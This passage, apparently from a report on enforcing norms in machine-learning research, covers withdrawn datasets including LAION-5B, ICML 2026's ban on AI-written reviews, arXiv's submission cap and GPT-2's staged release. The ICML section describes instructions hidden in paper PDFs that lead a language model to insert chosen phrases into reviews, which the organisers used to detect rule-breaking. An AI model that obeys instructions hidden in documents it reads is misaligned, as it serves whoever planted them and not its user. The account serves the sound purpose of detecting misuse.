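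The evidence of indifference is only anecdotal. Peng and colleagues found five posts on the discussion site Reddit asking where to get the two datasets after their withdrawal. In two of them, the poster mentioned the privacy investigations and asked anyway. Peng and colleagues also read online discussions about whether companies may use models trained on data licensed only for non-commercial research. One person replied that most people assume such licences don't cover the models, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". These remarks show that the attitude exists, but they are too few to show how common it is among researchers who publish papers.

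The publication record is good evidence of which copy of a dataset people used, but not of why they used it. It can show that copies remained available after the original was taken down. It cannot distinguish authors who had never heard of the withdrawal from those who knew and didn't care, because both would describe their data in the same way. Luccioni and colleagues assumed good faith and blamed poor communication, which is a reasonable basis for designing a remedy, but they did not test this explanation. A better test would be to tell authors that their data had been withdrawn and record who switched, who gave a reason for continuing to use it and who did neither.

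Tiny Images might have offered a partial test, because its creators had made a clear request. If confusion were the main problem, its use should have fallen further than that of the other two datasets. Nobody seems to have made the comparison. Some researchers did submit papers using Tiny Images to NeurIPS in 2021, the year after the request, since Bengio and colleagues list it among the withdrawn datasets they found in submissions. Anyone making the comparison would also have to decide how to count CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two very popular benchmarks that were drawn from Tiny Images and remain in use. The complaint about offensive labels hardly applies to CIFAR-10, which has ten ordinary categories, such as cats and lorries.

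Retracted papers show roughly how much clear labelling helps. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) includes a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a public database of research, listed 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted, yet 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one late citation, so most of these papers were falling out of use. Some of the citing authors may have been criticising the paper, or may have read a copy with no retraction notice. But if publicly marking a paper as retracted does not stop citations, removing a dataset without a notice probably won't either.

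### Lists, rules and searches

Conferences first tried to make sure researchers knew which datasets had been withdrawn. Sasha Luccioni, who had led the comparison of six datasets, was one of the ethics chairs at NeurIPS in 2022, when the conference published a list of deprecated datasets, which people should no longer use. Luccioni and colleagues wanted authors and reviewers to be able to check a dataset's status and learn what was wrong with it. The list could help only people who thought to consult it. The 2021 chairs had searched submissions for dataset names only late in the process, and had recommended that later organisers do so systematically. The 2022 chairs also ran searches, but the keywords they mention are subjects such as surveillance and facial recognition rather than dataset names.

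Searching for a dataset by name takes little effort, but it misses some uses. Even after reading the papers, Peng and colleagues could not tell which dataset had been used in 42 of 446 cases. Some authors wrote only that they had used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, when there were several, and others used abbreviations such as "ms1m". A paper that starts from a pretrained model may not mention the photographs the model was trained on.

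NeurIPS then turned its advice into a rule. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) reported that the conference had adopted the code that April. Under the code, authors should not use a dataset that its creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise it. The exception matters because critics need the data to examine what systems trained on it learned.

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* lists DukeMTMC-ReID as a dataset that should not appear in submissions. Most users of DukeMTMC data had used this version. The guidelines do not mention models already trained on withdrawn data, which accounted for 26 of the 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M that Peng and colleagues found.

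CVPR, the largest computer vision conference, has more authors who work on faces and surveillance. Its organisers added advice on withdrawn datasets to the *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021) eight days before the submission deadline, too late for most authors to repeat their experiments with other data. By 2023 CVPR was also telling authors not to use DukeMTMC-ReID. In *About Datasets*, a help page for conference authors, Kellenberger advises against using withdrawn data but allows that authors may feel they need it if a fair comparison is otherwise impossible. They must then explain the need in detail and expect close scrutiny. Some authors will claim the exception too easily, but the requirement is useful because it makes them give the reasons that are missing from the record.

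Luccioni and colleagues had proposed a fuller procedure. Creators who withdraw a dataset would publish a report with their reasons, a timetable, a way to appeal and a list of affected derivatives. They would also say who may still see the data for research or as legal evidence. Each dataset would have a permanent identifier, and a central repository would record its status. Authors would have to affirm that they had used no withdrawn data, or risk having their papers rejected. The affirmation would be another formality, but organisers could verify it, unlike answers to questions about social impact.

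Researchers have not adopted a common procedure for withdrawing datasets. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), creators still often withdrew datasets without giving a reason or telling people to stop using them. The website Papers with Code did put a warning on its page for Tiny Images. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) suggests letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups keep their own lists of deprecated benchmarks, partly because some benchmarks have no developers left to withdraw them. These groups may have their own reasons for wanting a benchmark gone, so under the proposal they should be especially open about why they list it.

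### Use in later years

No later count seems comparable to that of Peng and colleagues, so we can't say whether the lists and rules reduced the use of withdrawn data. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets. The first search found only projects for cleaning the data, and no machine learning system that used it. Peng and colleagues had found 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, but they had followed links from papers and searched for the names of the models. A search for a dataset's name can easily miss models trained on it, so the two results don't show a decline.

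Researchers have continued to use MS-Celeb-1M since Microsoft withdrew it in 2019. *MSConv* (2025) trained a face recognition method on 5.1 million images from MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and noted that the dataset had been widely used in recent years. Work already under way in 2019 can't explain a use six years later. *Double Trouble?* (2024) looked for duplicate pictures in face datasets, including another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. NeurIPS would arguably allow that as an audit, so a count of later uses would need to separate audits from model training.

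Some researchers have taken withdrawals into account. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a benchmark built from 30 years of computer vision tasks, discusses using the latest version of a dataset that its creators have not deprecated, such as the current ImageNet. ImageNet's creators had removed over 600,000 images in offensive categories in 2019 but kept the rest available. Researchers could therefore comply easily by changing versions, without giving up the benchmark.

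Journals can retract a paper after publication, which is a stronger sanction than conferences have used. Retraction Watch reported in *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* that journals had retracted several papers based on problematic datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Other papers using such datasets have appeared since.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B was far larger than the earlier datasets. LAION, a German non-profit, had collected links to 5.8 billion images on the web with their captions. Developers had trained well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. The same day, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking its datasets down and urged everyone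 who had LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION later offered a replacement.

LAION then compared its records with lists of known abuse images from Thiel and from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada. LAION (2024) reported on 30 August that it had removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and released the rest as Re-LAION-5B. It had also filtered out other suspect material, about 1% of the entries in one version and 3% in a stricter one. Users had to state their affiliation to get access. Anyone with older copies or derived datasets could compare them with the new index and delete any entries it lacked, without looking at illegal images.

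This approach dealt with several of the problems that followed the 2019 withdrawals. LAION gave a reason and clear instructions, and users could switch easily because the new version was nearly the same as the old one. Users also had a strong reason to switch, since keeping abuse images can be a crime. Some researchers have moved to the new version. For example, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) builds its collection of 19 million captioned images from Re-LAION-5B.

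Nobody appears to have counted how many researchers still use the old version, and the number can't be worked out from download figures. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, one cleaned LAION dataset had 4,269 downloads in a month, but some of the models listed as trained on it date from October 2023, before the cleaned version existed, so older models are evidently listed under the new dataset. Copies on university or company servers would not show up there.

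Models trained on the old data have been harder to withdraw. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time of the reissue. Other models remained available, and *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) gives the example of PLIP, a medical image model whose developers had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B.

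Such models are becoming harder to trace because developers disclose less about their data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI said it had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION data, but for a 2024 version the company mentioned only synthetic and "filtered publicly available data". The researchers suspect that scrutiny of LAION and of companies using its data contributed to this secrecy. If so, some developers responded to the criticism by disclosing less about their data, and outsiders can no longer tell whether they also changed the data itself.

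## The ban on AI-written reviews at ICML 2026 and the arXiv submission cap

In March 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had used AI to review other people's work after agreeing not to. Conferences had seldom been able to test whether people followed such a norm. ICML's test caught just under 5% of the reviewers under the ban, and many more admitted in an anonymous survey that they had broken it. In October, arXiv began limiting how many papers each person may submit. That rule is much easier to enforce, but there is little evidence yet of how authors have responded.

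### Two policies for reviewers

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using large language models altogether. For 2026, it offered two policies. Under Policy A, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, except inadvertently in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Under Policy B, they could use one to understand a paper and polish text they had written, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

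*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) explains that the program chairs expected any single policy to alienate a large part of the community. In November 2025 they had surveyed 1,100 of the previous year's reviewers and received 150 replies. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not among the options, so the chairs asked another 500 reviewers about a ban and received 74 replies. About 40% of these respondents strongly preferred a ban when they were reviewing, while about 30% strongly preferred limited LLM use. About half wanted a ban for reviews of their own papers.

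Fewer people asked for a ban when the choice was real than in the survey. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports that 16% of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference chose the ban, 34% chose limited use and 50% accepted either. Authors required the ban for 29% of papers in the main track. The survey was small, and people with strong views were probably more likely to answer it. Authors who required a ban for their own paper also had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed. The survey had reminded people of this condition, but it is easier to accept in a questionnaire than when they have five papers to review.

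The organisers assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. The exceptions were 486 reviewers whom area chairs invited late and everyone who reviewed position papers. About 63% of reviewers worked under the ban, and most of them had said they would accept either policy. This made ICML a favourable setting for a restrictive norm, since the people most opposed to the rule did not have to follow it.

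### How hidden text revealed AI use

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe how they caught violations. They added hidden text to every submission's PDF, readable by a language model but not visible to a person, with an instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew a different pair for each paper at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by chance. If both phrases appeared in a review, somebody checked it by hand, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was commenting on it.

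The organisers estimated the method's chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at about 1 in 10,000. But it misses many violations, because it mainly catches reviewers who give the whole PDF to a model and copy its answer. It would not detect a reviewer who asked a model to explain a theorem or pasted in a draft to improve the English. Other reviewers could find the instruction and remove it, which became easier once people learned of the trick early in the review period. Some models also did not follow the instruction, although most did in over 80% of the organisers' tests.

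The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. They described this as about 1% of all reviews, a total that includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. Kim and colleagues put the number of reviews under the ban at roughly 53,000, so about 1.5% of those were flagged. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban, and about 4.6% of them had at least one review flagged.

Only 51 of the 506 had flags on more than half of their reviews. Reviewers under the ban wrote about five reviews each, and the test would probably have flagged several reviews by someone who copied all five from a model. Most of the others therefore either used AI in this way for one or two papers or edited the text enough to remove the phrases from the rest. Using it for only one or two papers would fit people who fell behind and took a shortcut better than people who had never meant to keep their promise, but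 we can't tell from the flags which of the two happened.

### How many reviewers broke the ban

Kim and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey of reviewers in July and checked a sample of reviews with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The Pangram comparison in the table covers reviewers who were willing to accept either policy and whom the organisers then randomly assigned to one.

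| Measure | Under the ban | Under limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as wholly or partly AI-written | 52% | 65% |

The Pangram row is the best evidence that the ban changed what reviewers did. These reviewers were randomly assigned to a policy, so the difference of 13 percentage points is probably an effect of the ban, which would mean it reduced the share of reviews with AI text by about a fifth. That is a modest reduction, given that everyone in the comparison had agreed in advance to work under either policy. In the wider sample, Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written among people who had asked for the ban, and 47% among those who had only accepted it.

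The 52% figure is less reliable than the difference, because programs like Pangram often classify a person's own writing as AI-written if a model has polished it. Polishing a review with a language model broke the ban, but a reviewer might have done nothing wrong if a grammar checker had rewritten a few sentences without the reviewer noticing. ICML did not punish anyone based on the results of such programs.

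In the survey, 165 of the 732 reviewers who remembered being under the ban (22.5%) admitted using a language model. About 7% of all reviewers took part, and award-winning reviewers were overrepresented, although adjusting for this barely changed the result. The survey also excluded people whom the hidden text had caught. If 22.5% of uncaught reviewers broke the ban, the hidden-text test found about one offender in six. The true share of offenders may be higher, because some people won't confess even anonymously.

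Much of this use was probably less serious than having a model write the review. Under both policies, the most common uses were polishing text and understanding the paper, which Policy B allowed. But even under this looser policy, 36.5% of the 425 reviewers surveyed reported a use that ICML had explicitly forbidden. About a quarter had asked a model for feedback or questions to raise, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% used it to find strengths or weaknesses.

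People who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed the number of papers they had to review, a lack of time or uncertainty about what was allowed. Uncertainty is a reasonable excuse under Policy B, because clarifying a proof is hard to distinguish from checking it, but much less so under a complete ban. The workload excuse applies under both policies. Three quarters of those who used a model said it saved them time, so reviewers who followed the ban probably gave up something useful.

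Among reviewers who had not used a model and explained why, 62% cited the policy, often along with other reasons such as distrust of AI or a wish to form their own judgement. ICML displayed each reviewer's policy beside every paper assigned to them, so reviewers were unlikely to forget it.

Many area chairs seem not to have known that ICML's instructions barred them from using generative AI "in any form". Kim and colleagues even write that area chairs received no specific guidance. Of the 160 they surveyed, 75 had used a language model, and some of the others said they were unsure whether it was allowed. Nobody appears to have tested area chairs' writing for hidden phrases.

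The choice of policy made almost no difference to ICML's acceptance rate. In a randomized comparison of papers whose authors allowed either policy, ICML accepted 27.0% of those reviewed entirely under the ban and 26.5% of the rest. This weakens the argument that the ban protected the quality of decisions, but many people ignored the policy they were given, so the result compares the policies and not AI use itself. It also has no bearing on authors' objections to having unpublished work uploaded to a company's servers.

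### Rejecting papers for a reviewer's conduct

ICML deleted every flagged review and removed the 51 most frequent offenders from its pool of reviewers. Its heaviest penalty was to reject 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Every submission must have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", an author who reviews other papers in return for the reviews the submission receives. Of the 506 people caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the rejected papers were the ones they represented. The other 108 did not represent any paper still under review, so no papers were rejected because of them. The organisers' first announcement tied the rejections to all 506 people, and they corrected it on 26 March.

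Most authors who lost a paper had probably not broken the rule. ICML received 24,661 papers from 76,159 people, so the average paper had at least three authors. A student might lose months because a co-author had copied one review from a chatbot. That seems unfair to the student, who never made the promise that the co-author broke.

In their announcement, Agarwal and colleagues did not discuss co-authors. They said they regretted the disruption, and stressed that the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule and that trust within the community was at stake. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had already warned that the conference might reject every submission by a reviewer who neglected the job, "regardless of the merit of the submission", and listed breaking the AI policy as an example.

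ICML requires reciprocal reviewers because it expects authors to give back to the community for the reviews they receive, and a team whose nominee fails to review honestly arguably has not done its share. This would be a convincing reason to penalise the whole team if co-authors could supervise the nominee, but they can't, because reviewers must keep the papers they read confidential. The threat may still have discouraged some violations, since people who would risk their own reputation may be less willing to risk a student's paper. A ban on the individual would be fairer, and some survey respondents proposed multi-year bans on both reviewing and submitting.

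Some reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit what they had done and accept the result. In the survey, several people praised the hidden text but thought it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Others complained that rules nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". A few instead wanted a complete ban, because they expected any permitted use to expand.

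Kim and colleagues also asked whether people would want a different policy if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who wrote an answer, 315 said their preference would stay the same and only 29 said it would change. The rest described a policy without saying whether they had changed their minds. Support for a rule therefore did not depend on everyone following it for at least a large minority. But the question was about what other people should be allowed to do, and respondents did not have to give anything up to answer it.

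### Undisclosed AI use at ICLR

In 2026, ICLR instead allowed AI but required authors and reviewers to disclose it and take responsibility for the results. In response to complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR said it would desk-reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it. Reviewers who posted false claims or made-up references could also have their own submissions rejected.

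The organisers planned to use AI-detection programs only to choose which papers to examine. They would not act until an area chair or senior area chair had found concrete evidence, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. This protects people whom a program wrongly flags. But an author who checks every reference can hide extensive AI use with little risk, so in practice the rule punishes carelessness more than concealment. ICML could detect some AI use even in a competent review, because its organisers controlled the document that reviewers uploaded.

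That advantage disappears when the rule concerns how authors write their own papers. NeurIPS 2026 requires people to substantially write their own position papers, but an author can draft one with a model in private, and the organisers see only the finished text.

ICLR also asked authors to report reviews full of errors, and said that publishing reviews had helped outsiders find problems that are visible only across many papers. At ICML, area chairs could not see which policy a reviewer was under, so they could not tell whether an AI-polished review broke the ban.

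### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers per calendar month, in any field, and having three active at once. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also brought almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

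arXiv had already tried narrower restrictions, which Gault (2026) lists. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for submitting careless AI-generated work. The threshold for these bans resembles ICLR's. According to CERN Courier, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, wants "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations of papers that do not exist.

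A thin but accurate paper would pass that test, and arXiv complains that it receives many such papers, including sets made by splitting one study into several. Thomas Dietterich, who wrote the 2018 statement against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. He said that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up so much of the moderators' time that other people's work could wait for days or weeks. His support for a cap partly fits his 2018 aim of lowering the barriers to research progress, since long queues are also a barrier.

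Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, reasonably asks why everyone should have a limit if a small share of authors causes the trouble. Avasthi gives the examples of a laboratory with three papers ready after two years' work and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so an author with an unusual paper has a reason not to submit it. Avasthi would prefer software that checks whether real data and code support a paper.

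Boboris answers that moderators used to restrict people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, but AI has made that amount hard to judge. A uniform cap is blunt, but it spares volunteers from deciding whose output looks suspicious. For most honest authors, the cap means a wait of a few weeks, which matters mainly when a conference deadline is close or a rival group is working on the same idea.

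The cap counts a paper only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different members submit, and Avasthi pointed out that a business selling fake papers could do the same. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, so five astronomers who take turns submitting ten genuine papers are following the rule. Someone who generates ten papers with AI and adds four friends as authors to share the submissions is gaming it, but the two groups would look the same in arXiv's monthly total.

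arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The increase doesn't show that authors evaded the cap, because it limits each person's submissions but not the number of people who submit. If a few hundred prolific authors cut back while several thousand others posted one paper each, submissions would still increase.

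Submissions were also growing quickly before the cap. Doubling in two years means an average rise of nearly 3% a month, and at that rate October's total would have been about 41,500 without any change in policy. The actual total was about 600 higher, a difference that ordinary monthly variation or the timing of conference deadlines could easily explain. The October total is therefore no evidence that the cap reduced submissions overall, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without the cap.

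To look for evasion, arXiv would need to compare individual submitters before and after 1 October. The strongest sign would be that people who had rarely submitted papers began submitting them for a co-author who used to submit five or six a month. Someone would still have to read some of the papers to find out whether the new submitters had done any of the research.

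## The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse them. Conferences and arXiv can reject papers that break their rules, but OpenAI could not stop anyone else from building and publishing a similar model, which would end the delay.

GPT-2 is far weaker than today's models. By May 2024, people could train its smallest version from scratch in an hour and a half for about $20 (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024). The episode now matters as a record of how researchers behaved, because several groups soon trained models of similar size and had to decide whether to release them.

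### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a few lines, it could continue them for several paragraphs. Its best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but the model could do poorly on technical ones.

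OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 and released the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. In May it began calling this a "staged release", and it released the other versions over the following months.

| Size in parameters (learned numbers) | Release of the weights |
|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 |
| 355 million | May 2019 |
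| 774 million | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 |

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called its release decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that fewer organisations could do so at first, and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

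OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly to influence future publication norms, according to a senior employee interviewed for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis. The thesis draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. The employee called the decision partly "a symbolic thing" and thought that if the field did not start changing its norms while the idea still seemed like a joke, it would not be ready when the question became serious. OpenAI also wanted to speak before Google did. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a related model, and the employee did not expect Google to take an unusual approach to releasing it. Evidence that GPT-2 did little harm therefore counts against only part of the case for withholding it.

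From May, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected outsiders. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, names four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. Under the standard agreement, partners had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

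The partners found some reasons for concern. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples. Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. It had mostly watched public forums, where it could observe amateurs but probably not governments.

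OpenAI released the full model in November. It noted that other groups had already released larger models, and said it had kept to its plan so that the community would have a "test case" of a complete staged release.

### Objections and replies

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later wrote that people in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, while many machine learning researchers criticised it. Many critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI had given journalists access to the model before other scientists, and it was raising capital that year as it moved away from non-profit status.

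*OpenAI's GPT-2*, an essay by Ryan Lowe, answered this charge at length. Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, knew some of the people involved. Lowe accepted that OpenAI benefited from press coverage and that outsiders could not be sure of its motives, but thought the questions it raised deserved attention even if the company was acting out of greed. Lowe was more troubled by sarcastic jokes from famous researchers, because students would learn from them to dismiss the social effects of their field. The essay proposed a workshop on release norms and a "safety checklist" for authors.

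Lowe was right that a company's motives don't settle whether its model is dangerous, but they matter to other laboratories deciding whether to make a sacrifice on its advice. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought its strategy "could have been much better" and criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Shevlane suggests that any laboratory would struggle to avoid suspicion about its motives, because warning that a model poses a new danger means saying that the model can do something new, which other researchers hear as a claim for scientific credit.

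Critics also objected that outsiders could not verify the results or study the model's faults. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) made this argument most strongly. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could easily pay to build its own. Small organisations could not afford to, yet they would need the same tools to recognise and answer disinformation. Howard ended undecided ("Frankly, I don't know"), having also compared a sudden release to publishing a software flaw before anyone can fix it, which computer security researchers try to avoid.

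OpenAI partly met the objection about detection in May, when it published about 250,000 samples of text for each model size and setting, so that people could study the output without the weights. Its results gave some reason to doubt that detection would be an adequate defence. In August it estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and in November its best one caught about 95% of the largest model's text. Outsiders with full access might have built a better detector, but it would have had to be much better to be useful by OpenAI's estimate.

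Others thought GPT-2 was too weak to be dangerous. One researcher noted on Twitter that it had improved the best score on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text only from 18.3 to 17.5 (lower is better), and added, "So it's dangerous now." Lowe and Howard agreed that OpenAI had invented no new method and had mainly made an earlier model bigger. But the unicorn story shocked Lowe, who remembered searching a dialogue system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and Howard thought that showing what is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology.

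The critics were probably right about the harm GPT-2 itself could do, judging by the misuse anyone observed. But a small gain on a prediction test was poor evidence for their view, because such a test doesn't measure whether readers will believe an article. Cornell's readers gave the three largest versions average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Most of the gain in credibility from the medium to the largest version was therefore already available in August, and OpenAI cited the small remaining gain as a reason to release the largest version.

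Some defenders cared more about the precedent than about GPT-2. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that AI research could make sustainable progress only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

The last common objection was that somebody would soon copy GPT-2 anyway. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could do it "within a month or two". Howard estimated that a copy would cost about $50,000 for a month on 80 rented processors, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and expected it to take at least a couple of months. Howard still thought the delay was useful because it would give people some time to prepare.

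### What other groups did with similar models

The table classifies the main decisions of 2019 by the closest of the five responses to a constraint.

| Group | When | Decision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May | Promised to release nothing larger than OpenAI had | Substantive compliance |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | May | Withheld the largest versions until September, but criticised OpenAI | Substantive compliance and resistance |
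| Connor Leahy | June | Announced a release, then cancelled it | Resistance, then substantive compliance |
| AI21 Labs | By August | Released only a small version | Substantive compliance |
| NVIDIA (Megatron) | August | Released the code but not the model | Minimal compliance |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | August | Released a model of 1.5 billion parameters | Resistance |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | September | Released a model of 1.6 billion parameters | Resistance |

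Nobody needed to use exit, since the norm did not belong to any venue or platform that a researcher could leave.

Several of the groups that complied did not believe the model was dangerous. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed a great deal from GPT-2, so it would have been unfair to release a large version first. The company also assumed that OpenAI would soon publish its own. These groups count as substantive compliers because they changed what they released in response to the norm, whether or not they agreed with the reasons for it. However, they gave up little by complying, and probably only for a short time.

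NVIDIA's case is less clear. Its Megatron model had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. The OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA had withheld it to avoid bad publicity, but this evidence is second-hand. NVIDIA sells the processors people use to train models, so it had a commercial reason to publish the code and little reason to give away the model. Anyone with enough processors could use that code to train something similar. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model that June and did not release it, but we have too little evidence of their reasons to classify the decision.

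The team behind Grover wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered only limited access through a demonstration, so they built their own model. Grover wrote fake news, and the team built it to detect such text. They released the smaller versions, the training code and the detectors, and gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers would then have no defence when somebody else built a better model. Zellers still did not publish the largest version, mainly because doing so might "rub people the wrong way".

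Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who distrusted OpenAI's motives and found the withheld model exciting. In June he announced that he had made a copy of the largest GPT-2 and promised to publish it unless somebody gave him a good reason not to. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called the next day and described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy took the risk more seriously after the call but still leaned towards publishing.

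A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then argued instead that although releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, the field needed a norm of letting people take their time when they were worried about a model. Leahy changed sides at once, not wanting to become famous as the first person to break this norm. Leahy told Shevlane that the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

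Leahy followed through despite giving up attention, which is good evidence that an argument about norms can succeed where one about harm has failed. But Leahy already admired the institute, and the same argument might have annoyed somebody else. The sacrifice was also smaller than it first seemed, because the model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, Leahy admitted to mistakes in measuring it.

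Two master's students at Brown University released their replication of GPT-2 on 22 August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that the pair had no experience with language models and had used about $50,000 worth of computing to train theirs. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Zellers had made much the same argument but withheld the largest Grover model.

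Researchers at Salesforce, a software company, argued that scientists could not be expected to regulate themselves. Users of the company's CTRL model could ask for text in a particular style, such as that of posts on a forum about conspiracy theories. This weakened the argument that such models were too hard to steer to be useful to propagandists. Salesforce asked people not to use CTRL to promote violence or hatred, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

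### Restraint, cost and free computing

On 20 August OpenAI concluded from the first six months of the staged release that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a model of the largest size. Two days later, Gokaslan and Cohen published their replication of the largest model.

OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days, but people could download a rough equivalent after 189 days, or just over six months. Shevlane estimates that the delay for a malicious user was about four to seven months and calls the experiment a partial success. This delay was considerably longer than the month or two that critics had predicted, although they were estimating how quickly someone could copy the model, not how soon someone would publish a copy.

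The Grover team's decision gives a rough idea of how much of the delay came from restraint. The team had a model of similar size by late May, about three and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, and Shevlane had the impression that Zellers would have been happy to publish it. Doing so would have made the delay a little over half as long. The comparison is imperfect because Grover specialised in news, and some other groups may have had models earlier. But it suggests that restraint and the difficulty of building a model contributed about equally.

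The Grover team also unintentionally shortened the delay by publishing its training code, even though it withheld the model. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the code and kept most of its settings, which saved them much of the work of building a replacement.

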